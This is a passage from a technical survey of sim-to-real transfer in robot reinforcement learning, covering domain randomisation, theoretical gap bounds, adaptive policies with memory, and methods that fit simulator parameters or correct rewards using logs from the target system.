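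The best-known result came from a robot hand manipulating a Rubik's cube, which the simulator modelled only roughly. After months of training and about 13,000 years of simulated experience, the hand completed a hard sequence of 43 turns and flips in two of ten trials, and at least half of it in six. In those trials, sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces. When the hand relied on cameras alone, it never completed the sequence. A policy trained for about two weeks with manually set randomisation ranges never reached the halfway point.

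Mehta and colleagues' method, active domain randomisation, keeps the outer limits fixed and changes how often training visits each part of the range. Both methods are abbreviated to ADR. A second learning system proposes parameter values and is rewarded when a classifier can distinguish the policy's behaviour in the proposed simulator from its behaviour in a standard one. This is meant to concentrate training on simulators that are difficult for the policy. In LunarLander, the method first sampled almost uniformly, then concentrated on strong engines until the policy performed well with them, and finally moved to weak ones. The resulting policy came close to the performance of one trained on the hand-picked range from 8 to 11, without anyone having to know beforehand that weak engines were hard.

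This adversarial approach depends on sensible outer limits. Behaviour in a simulator where the task is impossible is also easy to distinguish from normal behaviour, so a range that included engine strengths of 5 could shift training towards episodes from which the agent learns nothing.

Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, state the goal as a constrained optimisation. Their method, DORAEMON, looks for the most varied distribution on which the policy still succeeds often enough:

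maximise H(p) subject to P(success) ≥ α

H(p) is the entropy of the distribution, a measure of its spread, and α is the required success rate. For a uniform range, the entropy is the natural logarithm of its width, and the entropies of independent parameters add. Doubling the width of any one range therefore adds about 0.69 to the total entropy.

The method tests a wider distribution without extra trials. It reuses the episodes the policy has just completed, weighting each by p_new(ξ)/p_old(ξ), the ratio of its probability under the proposed distribution to that under the current one. The weighted share of successes estimates the policy's success rate under the proposed distribution. This estimate becomes unreliable when the two distributions differ greatly, so the method limits the size of each change, and it can step back if success falls below α. By contrast, Tiboni and colleagues note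 that OpenAI's original implementation spent half its training time at the limits of the ranges.

In simulation, DORAEMON's policies solved standard tasks over a wider range of dynamics than those of the methods it was compared with. A policy also made a real robot arm push a box whose weight, centre of mass and contact properties were unknown, without further training. However, entropy weights all parameters equally, so the method will tend to widen the ranges that reduce the policy's performance least, which may not be the ones engineers are most uncertain about. Finding the real system's parameter values requires data from that system.

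### A bound on the gap to the best real policy

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-Real Transfer*, analyse how far a policy trained with DR can fall short of the best policy for the real system. They consider M candidate simulators, drawn with equal probability, and assume that training finds the best possible history-dependent policy for the average objective. If every two simulators differ by at least δ in the next-state probabilities of some state and action, the gap is at most of the order of

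D · M³ · log(MH) · log²(SMH/δ) / δ⁴

H is the number of steps in an episode and S is the number of states. The diameter, D, bounds the expected number of steps the quickest policy takes to get from any state to any other.

The proof compares the DR policy with a policy that first tests which simulator it is in and then acts optimally. If C is the most that this second policy loses in any of the M simulators, the DR policy's average loss is also at most C, because it has the highest average return. Its losses over all M simulators therefore add up to at most MC. In the worst case, all of this loss falls on the one simulator that matches the real system, so optimising an average contributes one factor of M. The other two factors come from the bound on what the second policy loses while it tests.

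If some simulators are nearly identical, no policy can reliably tell them apart, and the bound becomes

D · √(M³ · H · log(MH))

This grows more slowly than the episode length H, so the average loss per step shrinks as episodes get longer. Chen and colleagues also prove that, for any policy, there is some set of simulators where the gap is at least of the order of √(DMH), so the dependence on H cannot improve much.

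The dependence on M makes both bounds very loose. Ten values each for friction, weight and delay give 1,000 simulators, so M³ is a billion. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the gap can never exceed H. Even with every other factor set to 1, either bound would be lower than H only for episodes of more than a billion steps. An arm that acts 12 times a second would need over two and a half years to complete one such episode. Fickinger and colleagues derive a somewhat tighter version for distinguishable simulators, but it still contains M³. They attribute the poor scaling partly to uniform randomisation ignoring any data from the real system.

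For continuous ranges, M is infinite, so Chen's group use a bound that doesn't depend on M. Its main term is divided by the probability that a random draw is close to the real system. Doubling the widths of ten ranges around the true values divides that probability by 1,024, which makes the term about a thousand times larger if nothing else changes. The bound also requires returns to change smoothly between simulators near the real one.

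The theorem's most important assumption, that the real system is among the candidates, did not hold for OpenAI's hand. The simulator applied forces directly to the joints, whereas tendons move the real fingers, and it left out the screw holes in which a block could catch. No choice of friction or mass would have removed these differences. The theorem therefore cannot explain why the transfer worked as well as it did, although random forces and delays may have partly compensated for the differences.

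The bounded diameter is also a strong condition, because it requires that the system can always recover. The system can recover when a part is in the wrong corner of the bench, but not when the part has fallen on the floor. Chen and colleagues show that without this condition the gap can grow in proportion to H, as it would for a policy that fails throughout.

### Recent theory and current practice

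Chen's theorems also assume a finite number of states and actions. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026) notes that the known bounds on the sim-to-real gap require at least a finite number of actions, whereas robot commands are often continuous. Researchers have made more progress with continuous commands in linear quadratic control, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and command, plus noise, and the cost is a quadratic function of the state and command.

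*Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (2025) proves that DR with a suitable distribution uses data as efficiently as possible in the long run. Its performance gap from the optimal controller shrinks at the same rate as that of certainty equivalence, which designs a controller for the single best estimate of the system. For robust control, which designs for the worst case, the paper improves the known bound on this gap from a rate of 1/√N to 1/N, where N is the number of samples. The bounds for DR are still better by a factor that depends on the system. These results support using a well-chosen distribution, but not wide ranges in general.

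Even with a good distribution, training might stop at a poor policy. *Policy Gradient for LQR with Domain Randomization* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) proves that policy gradient, a standard training method, reaches the best memoryless controller for a finite sample of linear systems if the systems are similar enough. The 2026 paper extends this result to controllers that use a fixed number of past states. The systems must still be similar, and training must start from a controller that stabilises all of them, which the method finds by gradually lengthening the controller's memory. Fujinami's group acknowledge that the similarity condition may be stricter than necessary, since one controller can sometimes stabilise very different systems.

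Their 2026 paper describes DR as the standard way to make policies trained in simulation more robust. In the cart-pole study of the same year, a moving cart had to swing up a pole and balance it. The researchers sampled parameters near their nominal values and moved the policy to the real system without further training. For a simple machine with well-known parameters, a narrow range set by hand is still a reasonable choice.

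## Policies that adapt: memory and inferred context

A policy without memory has to give the same response in every environment that looks the same at that moment, so a wide training range often forces it to compromise. Memory loosens this constraint, as the single-number system in the 2026 paper by Fujinami and colleagues shows:

x_{t+1} = a·x_t + u_t, where a is either 1.1 or −1.1

Without control, the magnitude of x grows by 10% a step in both cases, and with a = −1.1 x also changes sign every step. No memoryless controller u_t = k·x_t can stabilise both systems.

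Now let the controller ignore the current state and use only the previous one, with u_t = −0.21·x_{t−1}. The solutions of the resulting recursion are combinations of powers zᵗ, where z satisfies

z² − a·z + 0.21 = 0

For a = 1.1, the roots are z = (1.1 ± √0.37)/2, or about 0.85 and 0.25. For a = −1.1, they are about −0.85 and −0.25. All four have absolute values below 1, so x decays to zero in both systems, eventually by about 15% a step.

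This works because the previous state carries information about a, so the controller can respond to a without calculating it. With a = 1.1, successive states soon have the same sign, so subtracting part of the previous one pushes x towards zero. With a = −1.1, successive states alternate in sign, so the same formula pushes in the opposite direction, as that system requires.

Larger differences need more memory. One earlier state is enough for any such pair smaller than ±2. Fujinami's procedure lengthens the memory until training succeeds, and for ±2 it stopped at the current state and four earlier ones.

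The paper's convergence theorem for policy gradient does not explain these results. The theorem requires the systems to be similar, and increasingly so as the memory lengthens, but in the examples policies with longer memory can handle larger differences between systems. Fujinami and colleagues acknowledge this conflict.

For some pairs of systems, no single linear controller works on both, however long its memory. In the system x_{t+1} = x_t + b·u_t, for example, let b be either 1.1 or −1.1, so that the same command moves the state in opposite directions. If x has settled at 1, a linear controller's command is the sum of its gains. To move x back towards 0, that sum would have to be negative when b is 1.1 and positive when b is −1.1. A nonlinear controller could make a small test push, measure which way x moves and set the sign of its later commands accordingly.

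### Uncertainty as a hidden variable

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, give a general argument for such testing. Limited training data are consistent with many possible environments, and a policy in a new one does not know which of them it faces. The answer stays fixed throughout the episode and affects what happens, so it acts as a hidden variable. They call the resulting problem an *epistemic POMDP*, a partially observable MDP in which the hidden part comes from the learner's own uncertainty. If D is the training data and J_M(π) is the return of policy π in environment M, the expected return at test time is

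E_{M∼P(M|D)}[J_M(π)]

After a history h of observations and actions, the probabilities change by Bayes' rule:

P(M|D, h) ∝ P(M|D) · P(h|M)

Suppose a part slides far with probability 0.8 on an oiled bench and 0.1 on a rough one, and the two benches are equally likely. One long slide raises the probability that the bench is oiled to 89%, and a second raises it to 98%.

The best policy may take an action partly because its result helps identify the environment. In the earlier example with two benches, a hard push earned 1 on the rough bench and −1 on the oiled one, while a medium push earned 0 on the rough bench and 1 on the oiled one. If an episode consists of ten pushes on the same bench, always pushing medium earns 5 on average. A policy that starts with a medium push and switches to hard pushes if that push earns 0 gets 9 on the rough bench and 10 on the oiled one, an average of 9.5.

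The argument also applies when the policy can see everything relevant. Ghosh and colleagues imagine a robot that has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. A hand-drawn map shows their enclosure, but the robot has learned to read maps from only a few zoos. It could instead look through the windows, which succeeds 95% of the time in any zoo. Reading the map always works in the training zoos, so standard training favours it. If the robot misreads more than 5% of new maps, looking through the windows is the better strategy, even though it was not the best in any training zoo.

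They also turned image classification into an RL problem, in which the agent guesses an image's label until it is right and loses a point for each mistake. Suppose that, given the training data, three labels have probabilities of 80%, 15% and 5%. An agent that always guesses the most likely label will never finish one episode in five. An agent that remembers its guesses can try the labels in order of probability, which averages only 0.25 mistakes. Without memory, the best strategy is to guess at random in proportion to the square roots of the probabilities, which averages 1.27 mistakes.

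Ghosh and colleagues trained four linked policies on overlapping samples of 200 Procgen levels. On unseen levels, the combined policy did better than standard PPO in maze, heist and dodgeball, and about equally well in bigfish. But the combined policy has no memory, so the result mainly supports acting less predictably under uncertainty. Keshari found that agents in miner did far worse when they always took their most probable action, which supports the same conclusion.

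*Offline RL Policies Should be Trained to be Adaptive* (Ghosh, Ajay and colleagues, 2022) extends the argument to a fixed log from a single environment. In its example, most recorded drives across a city use the main roads, but a few suggest that a side street is faster. A pessimistic policy avoids the side street because there is little data on it. An adaptive policy tries it and turns back if it is blocked. Ghosh and colleagues prove that even the best memoryless policy, pessimistic or not, can perform far worse than the best adaptive one. However, this advantage depends on being able to recover from a failed attempt, and a policy cannot try again after a test push sends a part onto the floor.

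### Teachers that know the environment

The usual way to give a policy memory is a recurrent network, which carries a summary from one step to the next. OpenAI's robot hand used one, and Chen and colleagues assume a history-dependent policy in their bound on the sim-to-real gap. Reward alone gives the network little guidance about what to remember. *Teacher-student training* makes this easier to learn by first training a policy that receives the simulator's parameters as input, then training a network to use recent history in place of those parameters.

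*RMA* (Rapid Motor Adaptation; Kumar, Fu and colleagues, 2021) applied this to a four-legged robot weighing about 12 kg. In the first stage, the policy learned to walk in a simulator with random loads, friction and motor strengths. An encoder compressed 17 numbers describing the robot and the ground into an eight-number code, z, which the policy received along with the robot's state. The encoder and policy learned together to maximise reward, so z had to capture what mattered for movement rather than the exact physical values.

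In the second stage, an *adaptation module* learned to estimate z from the last 50 states and actions (half a second) by minimising the squared error ‖ẑ − z‖². The module can infer z from these because the ground and the load affect how far the joints move in response to a command. Kumar and colleagues collected the training data by letting the robot walk using the module's own estimates, including its bad early ones, while the simulator supplied the correct z. Data from good walks alone would have contained few stumbles. DAgger addresses the same problem for cloned policies.

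They then tested several methods in simulation, with slightly wider parameter ranges than in training and conditions that changed about once a second.

| Method | Information about the environment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | True code z | 76.2% |
| RMA | Code estimated from the last half-second | 73.5% |
| Domain randomisation | No code | 62.4% |
| System identification | Estimates of the physical parameters | 56.5% |

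RMA recovered most of the teacher's advantage over plain domain randomisation. Estimating the physical parameters directly worked less well, perhaps because different parameters can have the same effect. For instance, a heavier part and a rougher bench both shorten a slide, and a controller may not need to distinguish between the two.

With plastic wrapped round its feet, the real robot crossed an oily plastic sheet in 90% of runs. In one analysed run, two components of the estimated code shifted when the robot slipped and stayed shifted while it walked on the sheet. The robot got down steps on a hiking trail in 70% of trials, although it had not trained on stairs. Kumar and colleagues tried giving the history directly to a single network, but the simulated robot walked unnaturally and performed poorly.

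A teacher that knows its environment has no reason to test it, so a student that copies the teacher's actions may not learn to test it either. A teacher might push hard on the rough bench and gently on the oiled one. Before the first push, a student cannot tell the benches apart, so it would copy each action half the time and earn 0 on average, whereas a medium push would earn 0.5. The problem is smaller for a walking robot because ordinary steps already reveal a lot about the ground.

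The method also relies on a simulator. Logs from real workshops rarely include the true friction, and they cannot show what would have happened if the student had acted on its own estimates.

### Inferring the context from logs

*Offline meta-RL* trains on logs from several related tasks so that the policy can infer a new task from a little experience. Many methods use a *context encoder*, a network E that converts each transition into a vector and averages the results:

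z = average of E(s, a, r, s′)

The policy then chooses its action from the current state and z. The transitions come from the log of one task in training and from the policy's own attempts at test time. The encoder doesn't need the friction or any other parameter, but it does need transitions grouped by task, and many versions also need the reward at test time.

In *TEA*, Ormancı, Swazinna and colleagues trained BCQ on data from five simulated pole-balancing carts with different masses and pole lengths, then tested it on ten others. Adding a four-number code to the state raised the average return from 48.7 to 63.7. Three of the ten carts accounted for more than three quarters of the gain, and two hardly improved. Calculating the code required five short sequences from each new cart, so the test was not strictly zero-shot.

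### Mistaking the operator for the environment

A context encoder can learn to identify who collected the data instead of the environment it came from. Suppose the operators on the rough bench always push hard and those on the oiled bench always push gently. The encoder can then separate the two logs perfectly using only the force of the pushes, without using how far the parts slide. If the trained policy starts with a hard push on an oiled bench, the encoder will classify the bench as rough, and the policy will keep pushing hard.

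Information theory shows where the fault lies. Let I(z; X) be the mutual information between the code and a transition X, a measure of how much one reveals about the other. It has two parts:

I(z; X) = I(z; s, a) + I(z; r, s′ | s, a)

A log records which states and actions occurred, which depends heavily on the operator, and how the environment responded to them. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Nakhaei, Scannell and colleagues, 2026) describes three earlier methods that summarise logs as codes but treat these two kinds of information differently. FOCAL pulls codes from the same task together and pushes those from different tasks apart, which rewards encoding any difference between the logs, including the operators' habits. CSRO adds a penalty for encoding which states and actions occurred. UNICORN trains the code to help predict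 the reward and next state given the state and action, which favours information about the environment's response.

None of these methods can make up for comparisons missing from the data. If nobody pushed hard on the oiled bench, the logs contain no evidence of how the effect of a hard push differs between the benches. A prediction model could fit both logs without using z, because the push alone would be enough to predict the outcome. The same lack of overlap made the average environment misleading when Wang and colleagues pooled their logs.

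### Predicting several steps ahead

Nakhaei and colleagues' own method trains the encoder together with a model that predicts five steps ahead. A small difference in friction may barely affect the next state but become clear after several steps. The model does not predict raw observations. It predicts a compressed version of the state, x, and the reward, and its loss is

Σ_h γʰ · (‖predicted x − actual x‖² + (predicted r − actual r)²)

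where h runs over the five steps. The full method, called TC in the table below, adds an objective that separates the codes of different tasks, and then trains the policy with IQL. The learned model only shapes the codes and plays no part in choosing actions.

The theoretical analysis splits the error in a policy's estimated value into three sources: the compression of the state, the prediction model and the inference of the task. With rewards of at most R in size, the total error is at most

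ε_R/(1 − γ) + γR·ε_P/(1 − γ)²

where ε_R and ε_P each add up the three sources, for rewards and next states respectively. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, an ε_P of only 0.01 already allows an error of 99, so the bound is too loose to guarantee much. The split is more useful as a diagnosis. When Nakhaei and colleagues estimated the three errors, task inference was the largest in most environments.

They tested nine families of simulated robots, each with 20 training tasks, ten new tasks from the same ranges and ten from other ranges. The data for each task came from every stage of an online agent's training, from random to near-expert play. The code started each test at zero and changed with each step the policy took. The table compares the method with CSRO, the earlier method with the highest average. Each cell gives the return on new tasks from the training ranges, then the return on tasks from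 other ranges.

| Robot and what varies | Position of the other ranges | CSRO | TC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah, target speed | Between training ranges | 557 → 604 | 706 → 756 |
| Finger, target speed | Between training ranges | 774 → 823 | 943 → 948 |
| Walker, target speed | Between training ranges | 767 → 767 | 786 → 773 |
| Cheetah, length and speed | Beyond them | 828 → 814 | 935 → 866 |
| Finger, length and speed | Beyond them | 898 → 763 | 972 → 887 |
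| Walker, length and speed | Beyond them | 883 → 612 | 937 → 788 |
| Hopper, mass | Beyond them | 451 → 544 | 566 → 583 |
| Walker, friction | Beyond them | 504 → 475 | 578 → 474 |
| Ant, direction | Beyond them | 699 → 399 | 756 → 411 |

The new method had the highest average return in every family on the training ranges, and in eight of the nine on other ranges. Its losses were small when the new values fell between those seen in training, but reached 16% for the walker's length and speed and 18% for its friction. On friction beyond the training range, it did no better than CSRO. The ant's large drop is hard to interpret because the listed training directions cover a full circle, so the "new" directions are physically the same as some of the training directions.

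Averaged over all nine families, return was about 10% lower outside the training ranges than inside them for the new method, and 9% lower for CSRO. Better inference therefore raised performance both inside and outside the ranges but did not narrow the relative gap between the two.

Entirely new tasks were much harder. In Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, Nakhaei and colleagues trained their method on ten kinds of task, such as opening a window, and tested it on five others. It succeeded in 83.5% of attempts on the training kinds and 15% on the new ones, where no other method exceeded 5.5%. More variety again helped with new kinds. Training on 45 kinds raised success on new ones to 24%, although success on the training kinds fell to 58.7%. An encoder that can identify a familiar kind of variation gives the policy little help with a skill it has never learned.

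### Sequence models that adapt in context

A transformer that receives the whole interaction so far can serve as both the encoder and the policy. Its weights stay fixed, but its actions can change as the history grows, which researchers call *in-context learning*. The position paper *From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* argues that, besides having access to the history, a policy must sometimes try uncertain actions and correct itself when they fail. Decision Transformers use past context, but they typically stay close to the behaviour in their dataset.

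The example of the two benches suggests why. If every operator already knew the bench, no recorded episode will show an operator making a test push and then changing approach. A sequence model trained on those episodes is likely to learn that hard pushes follow hard pushes, which is the operator problem again. Logs in which people try something, fail and adjust would be more useful, even though their average return would be lower.

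The paper favours a Bayesian alternative, in which a history-dependent policy trains across many models of the environment that all fit the logged data. This resembles domain randomisation, except that the range of environments has to come from the data rather than from an engineer. The policy can then practise testing its surroundings before deployment. But calculating the range exactly is usually infeasible, and relaxing pessimism brings back the overestimated values that pessimism was meant to control. The paper cites evidence that longer simulated episodes reduce this overestimation, and accepts that some pessimism may still be necessary.

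One objection is that offline training should produce a safe starting point and leave adaptation to later online learning. That is reasonable where many online trials are practical, but where trials are limited, a policy that gives an action almost no probability will rarely try it and so rarely discover that it works.

Existing benchmarks rarely measure whether a policy improves with experience. The paper proposes testing each policy for several episodes in the same new environment, letting it keep its memory between them, and reporting the return for each episode. If an arm misses the spot on its first attempt at an oiled bench and succeeds on the next nine, a one-episode test would count it as a failure, but the proposed test would show the improvement.

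## Using recorded data from the target environment

A policy with memory can learn about the second workshop only once it is running there. Before then, the workshop may be able to record a few minutes of pushes on its oiled bench. This is too little data to train a policy from scratch, but engineers can use it to fit a simulator to the new bench or to correct the first workshop's much larger log. Neither approach is strictly zero-shot, because data from the target environment shapes the policy, but papers often use the term for any policy that runs without further training.

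### Fitting simulator parameters to a log

Offline domain randomisation (ODR) fits the distribution of simulator parameters to a log from the real system. Fickinger and colleagues define the fit as a maximum-likelihood problem. They use a Gaussian distribution N(μ, Σ), where the mean μ holds the central value of each parameter and the covariance Σ describes the spread. The best fit maximises

sum over i of log E_{ξ∼N(μ,Σ)}[P_ξ(s′_i | s_i, a_i)]

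where i runs over the recorded transitions and P_ξ gives the simulator's next-state probabilities with parameters ξ. A distribution scores well if simulators drawn from it would often have produced the next states that the real system produced.

Suppose the log contains five identical pushes, after which the part slid 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 cm. The simulator has one parameter, the length of the slide, and the position sensor adds noise with variance ε. The fitted mean is 20 cm. The fitted variance is the observed variance of 2 cm² minus ε, or zero if ε is larger than 2 cm². If ε is 0.5 cm², the fitted standard deviation is about 1.2 cm. If ε is 2 cm², sensor noise accounts for all the observed variation and the fitted standard deviation is zero.

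The spread therefore measures variation that no single simulator can reproduce, not how uncertain the engineers should be. Two pushes that both slid exactly 20 cm would give a spread of zero, even though two pushes are little evidence. This happens because the formula averages over the parameters separately for each transition, as if the bench could change between pushes. A Bayesian estimate would stay wide until more data narrowed it.

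### DROPO step by step

Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki (2022), in *DROPO*, had already put this idea into practice with an algorithm that works on any simulator that can start from a chosen state. It has six steps:

1. Record the real system while a person guides the robot by hand or a safe policy runs. Synchronise the sensors and resample their readings to match the simulator's time steps.
2. Guess a mean and a variance for each parameter, and draw K sets of parameters from the resulting distribution.
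3. For each recorded state, start a simulator in that state with each of the K sets, replay the next few recorded actions and note the state it reaches.
4. Calculate the mean m and variance v of the K results, add ε to v, and score the state s that the real system reached.
5. Add up the scores, adjust the means and variances to raise the total, and repeat from step 2 until they settle.
6. Train a policy with domain randomisation, using the fitted distribution.

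For a single state variable, the score in step 4 is

−½ · [log v + (s − m)²/v]

up to a constant. The second term favours a spread wide enough to include the real outcome, and the first penalises any further width. Because the recording plays no part in step 6, it doesn't have to show the task. It only has to contain movements that reveal the parameters.

DROPO fits ranges that are too wide when ε is too low, because it attributes sensor noise to the physics, and the spread vanishes when ε is too high. Tiboni and colleagues suggest raising ε until the average simulated outcome stops getting closer to the real one.

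### DROID, BayesSim and uniform ranges

Tsai, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *DROID*, fitted the randomisation ranges for a door-opening task to one human demonstration. Their method minimises the squared distance between the real and simulated movements. In the example of the five slides, the average squared error of a distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ is

2 + (μ − 20)² + σ²

so any spread makes the fit worse. Tiboni and colleagues give the general reason, which is that an average of errors over many simulators cannot be lower than the error of the best one. DROID therefore tends to end with a single simulator.

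Ramos, Possas and Fox (2019), in *BayesSim*, use Bayesian inference to estimate simulator parameters. They train a neural network on simulated episodes to predict a distribution over the parameters that produced each one, then apply it to an episode from the real robot. They report that randomising over the predicted distribution works better than randomising over uniform ranges. Because the network is trained only on simulated episodes, its prediction may be poor if the simulator could not have produced the real episode under any parameter setting.

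Tiboni and colleagues compared DROPO, DROID and BayesSim on a simulated one-legged hopper with four known masses. From eight seconds of data, DROPO and DROID both recovered all four masses almost exactly, with practically no spread. BayesSim estimated one mass at 5.3 kg instead of 3.9 kg. They then made the simulator's torso 1 kg too light and did not let the methods change it. DROPO shifted its estimates of the other three masses by up to 0.8 kg and gave them standard deviations of 0.2 to 0.8 kg. Its policies performed nearly as well as one trained in the target environment, while those from DROID and BayesSim did much worse. A fitted spread can compensate for a fault in the simulator, though the fitted masses are no longer the true ones.

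Tests on real robots give less clear evidence for the value of the spread. As a baseline, Tiboni and colleagues trained ten policies on uniform ranges chosen at random within the search limits, to represent an engineer who guesses the ranges instead of starting from measurements. In the first task, a robot had to hit a hockey puck so that it stopped at a target. DROPO and DROID performed about equally well, and both did significantly better than uniform randomisation. The robot hits the puck only once and cannot correct its course, so training with varied dynamics helps less.

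In the second task, a robot pushed a box with an off-centre load, and the methods had 13 seconds of recorded data. DROPO did best, and its closest attempts ended about 2 cm from the target. But its fitted distribution was extremely narrow, with a standard deviation of 0.13 grams around a mass of 1.065 kg, and less than 1% for both friction coefficients. The policy had effectively trained in one simulator, as DROID's had. DROPO's lead probably came from better central values rather than from randomisation, since the two methods' estimates of the box's centre of mass differed by about 4 cm.

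### Convergence to a single simulator

Fickinger and colleagues prove that the narrowing is what one should expect with enough data. They assume that the real system is one of the simulators, with parameters ξ*, and that the log consists of independent transitions from it. Their first theorem has four further conditions:

- The simulator's next-state probabilities are bounded and change continuously with the parameters.
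- The search covers a closed and bounded region.
- Every candidate distribution gives every recorded transition at least some fixed, positive probability.
- The parameters are identifiable, meaning that only a distribution concentrated at ξ* reproduces the real next-state probabilities.

Under these conditions, the fitted pair (μ, Σ) converges in probability to (ξ*, 0) as the log grows. A second theorem shows that if there is also a limit on how quickly the log-likelihood of a transition can change with μ and Σ, convergence is almost sure, meaning that with probability 1 the estimate gets arbitrarily close to the truth and stays there. Consecutive steps in a real log are not independent, so the theorems describe such logs only approximately.

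The limiting distribution has no spread, so ODR becomes system identification, with a single estimate for each parameter. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025), a survey, presents domain randomisation as a way to avoid painstaking system identification, so ODR brings back some of the work that randomisation was meant to save. If the simulator is exact, the lack of spread does not reduce the policy's performance on the bench that produced the log. But the policy is not trained for the same bench after a month of wear, or for the bench next to it.

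With a small log, the spread can also shrink while the mean is still wrong. Fickinger and colleagues therefore add an entropy bonus to the likelihood, which rewards a wider distribution. In a simulated lifting task with four unknown masses, the bonus reduced the error of the estimated means from 6.19 to 1.44 kg with 20 recorded episodes and from 3.35 to 2.28 kg with 40. Nearly all of this error comes from one body of 167 kg, and the error with the bonus was higher with 40 episodes than with 20, so part of the difference is probably noise. The experiment did not test whether a policy transferred better.

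The consistency theorems likewise concern the fitted distribution, not the return. *Provable Sim-to-Real Transfer via Offline Domain Randomization*, a version of the same paper, also compares the method with uniform randomisation over M candidate simulators. The earlier bound for uniform randomisation includes one factor of M because all of the policy's loss may fall on the true simulator. If a fitted distribution gives that simulator a probability above one half, the loss there is less than twice the average loss over the distribution. This removes the factor, so M³ in the bound becomes M² when the simulators are clearly distinguishable.

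This compares two upper bounds, and a lower upper bound does not prove that a policy earns more. With 1,000 simulators, M² is still a million. The comparison also holds only once the log is large enough, and the theorem does not specify how large. The evidence for better performance therefore still comes from experiments such as Tiboni's.

### Parameters that the log cannot separate

Identifiability depends on what the robot did while the log was running. Suppose the operators on the oiled bench only push parts slowly and at constant speed, and the log records the force. That force equals the friction coefficient times the mass times gravity (about 10 m/s²). If it is always 3 newtons, three very different parts fit the log equally well:

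| Mass | Friction coefficient | Force at constant speed | Slide after release at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 kg | 0.6 | 3 N | 8 cm |
| 1 kg | 0.3 | 3 N | 17 cm |
| 2 kg | 0.15 | 3 N | 33 cm |

The choice among the three candidates makes no difference for slow pushes. But it matters for a policy that shoves the part and lets go, because their predictions of how far the part will slide differ by a factor of four. A single recorded slide would be enough to choose between them, while more slow pushes would not help.

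Worse, the fit can look certain even when several pairs of mass and friction match the log. DROPO treats the parameters as uncorrelated, so a spread in either one would also spread the predicted force and lower the likelihood. The fit would therefore settle on one matching pair, depending on the starting guess, with almost no spread. A parameter that has no effect on the log, such as the friction of a part that never moves, could end up with any value.

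Fickinger and colleagues' third theorem covers the case without identifiability. The estimate then converges to the set of distributions that explain the recorded states and actions equally well, but the theorem does not determine which member it approaches. A milder form of this problem appeared in a simulated test of DROPO, where the box's true sideways friction had a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2. The recorded pushes mostly moved the box forwards, and DROPO estimated a mean of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.03. Engineers can reduce the problem by recording varied movements and keeping a wide range for any parameter that the movements did not test.

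If the simulator itself is wrong, no parameter values are correct. Fickinger and colleagues bound the resulting loss by the policy's shortfall in the fitted model plus

4H²Δ

where H is the length of an episode and Δ is the largest difference between the real and fitted next-state probabilities. With H = 100, rewards between 0 and 1 and Δ = 0.01, this term is 400, four times the highest possible return. The bound therefore offers little reassurance about an imperfect simulator. A fit can also hide the fault. If the simulator leaves out a delay in the motors, for example, the friction estimate may absorb its effect at the recorded speeds and then mislead a policy that moves faster.

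### Correcting rewards in a log from another bench

The other use of a small target log doesn't require a simulator. The first workshop's large log supplies most of the training data, and the small log shows where that workshop's dynamics no longer apply. *DARA* (Liu, Zhang and Wang, 2022) studies this problem for source and target environments with the same rewards but different dynamics. It points out that ordinary offline methods check whether the log covers a state and action, but not whether the recorded next state could follow in the target environment. The Bellman backup then bases its value estimate on an outcome that the oiled bench may never produce.

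DARA changes the rewards in the source log to compensate. It is an offline version of DARC, a method by Eysenbach and colleagues for agents that can still interact with both environments. The correction follows from comparing the probabilities of whole episodes. Let T_S and T_T be the transition probabilities in the source and target environments. Imagine an ideal set of target episodes in which each step contributes T_T · exp(r) to an episode's probability, so that episodes with high rewards are more common. When a policy π runs in the source environment, each step contributes T_S · π instead. To bring the policy's episodes as close as possible to the ideal ones, training maximises the average log ratio of the two, which adds up over the steps:

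r + log T_T(s′|s, a) − log T_S(s′|s, a) − log π(a|s)

The last term rewards variety in the policy's actions. The two middle terms are the reward correction:

Δr = log [T_T(s′|s, a) / T_S(s′|s, a)]

Suppose the log comes from the rough bench, where a hard push makes the part slide far with probability 0.1, while on the oiled bench the probability is 0.8. A recorded short slide gets a correction of log(0.2/0.9) ≈ −1.5, and a recorded long slide gets log(0.8/0.1) ≈ +2.1. Short slides follow 90% of the hard pushes in the log, so the average correction for a hard push is about −1.15. The average correction for an action is never positive, and it is zero only if the action has the same results on both benches, so the method favours actions that have similar results on both.

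Two classifiers can estimate the ratio without a model of either bench. One guesses which log a full transition (s, a, s′) came from, and the other guesses from s and a alone. By Bayes' rule,

Δr = log [p(target|s, a, s′) / p(source|s, a, s′)] − log [p(target|s, a) / p(source|s, a)]

The second term removes differences that arise only because the two groups of operators behaved differently. Without it, the correction would penalise actions just because they were less common in the second workshop.

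The correction can only change the weight of transitions that are in the source log. If a hard push always stops at 20 cm on the rough bench and always reaches 40 cm on the oiled one, T_T is zero for every recorded hard push and the penalty is theoretically infinite. The policy learns to avoid hard pushes, even when the part must slide 40 cm to reach its goal, because no source transition shows the part at 40 cm. The derivation works only if every outcome that matters in the target environment has some chance of occurring in the source. The classifiers also need target data for the relevant actions, and a few minutes of recording may include none.

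### Filtering and cautious backups

A method can discard a doubtful transition instead of lowering its reward. IGDF and OTDF do this by keeping only the source transitions that most resemble the target data. IGDF measures resemblance with mutual information, and OTDF uses optimal transport, which measures the least movement needed to match one set of data points to another.

*DADIFF* (Chen, Satheesh and colleagues, 2026) measures the mismatch with a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise from data. The model trains on next states from the target environment, then predicts the noise added to next states from the source. A large prediction error suggests that the transition doesn't fit the target dynamics. One variant subtracts a multiple of the error from the reward, and another keeps only the transitions with the lowest errors. The paper reports better results than earlier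 methods on four simulated robots with changes to friction, gravity, joints and limbs. The agent still collects a small amount of data in the target environment, so the method is not fully offline. With a fixed log, a large error might also mean that the log has too few similar states for the model to learn from.

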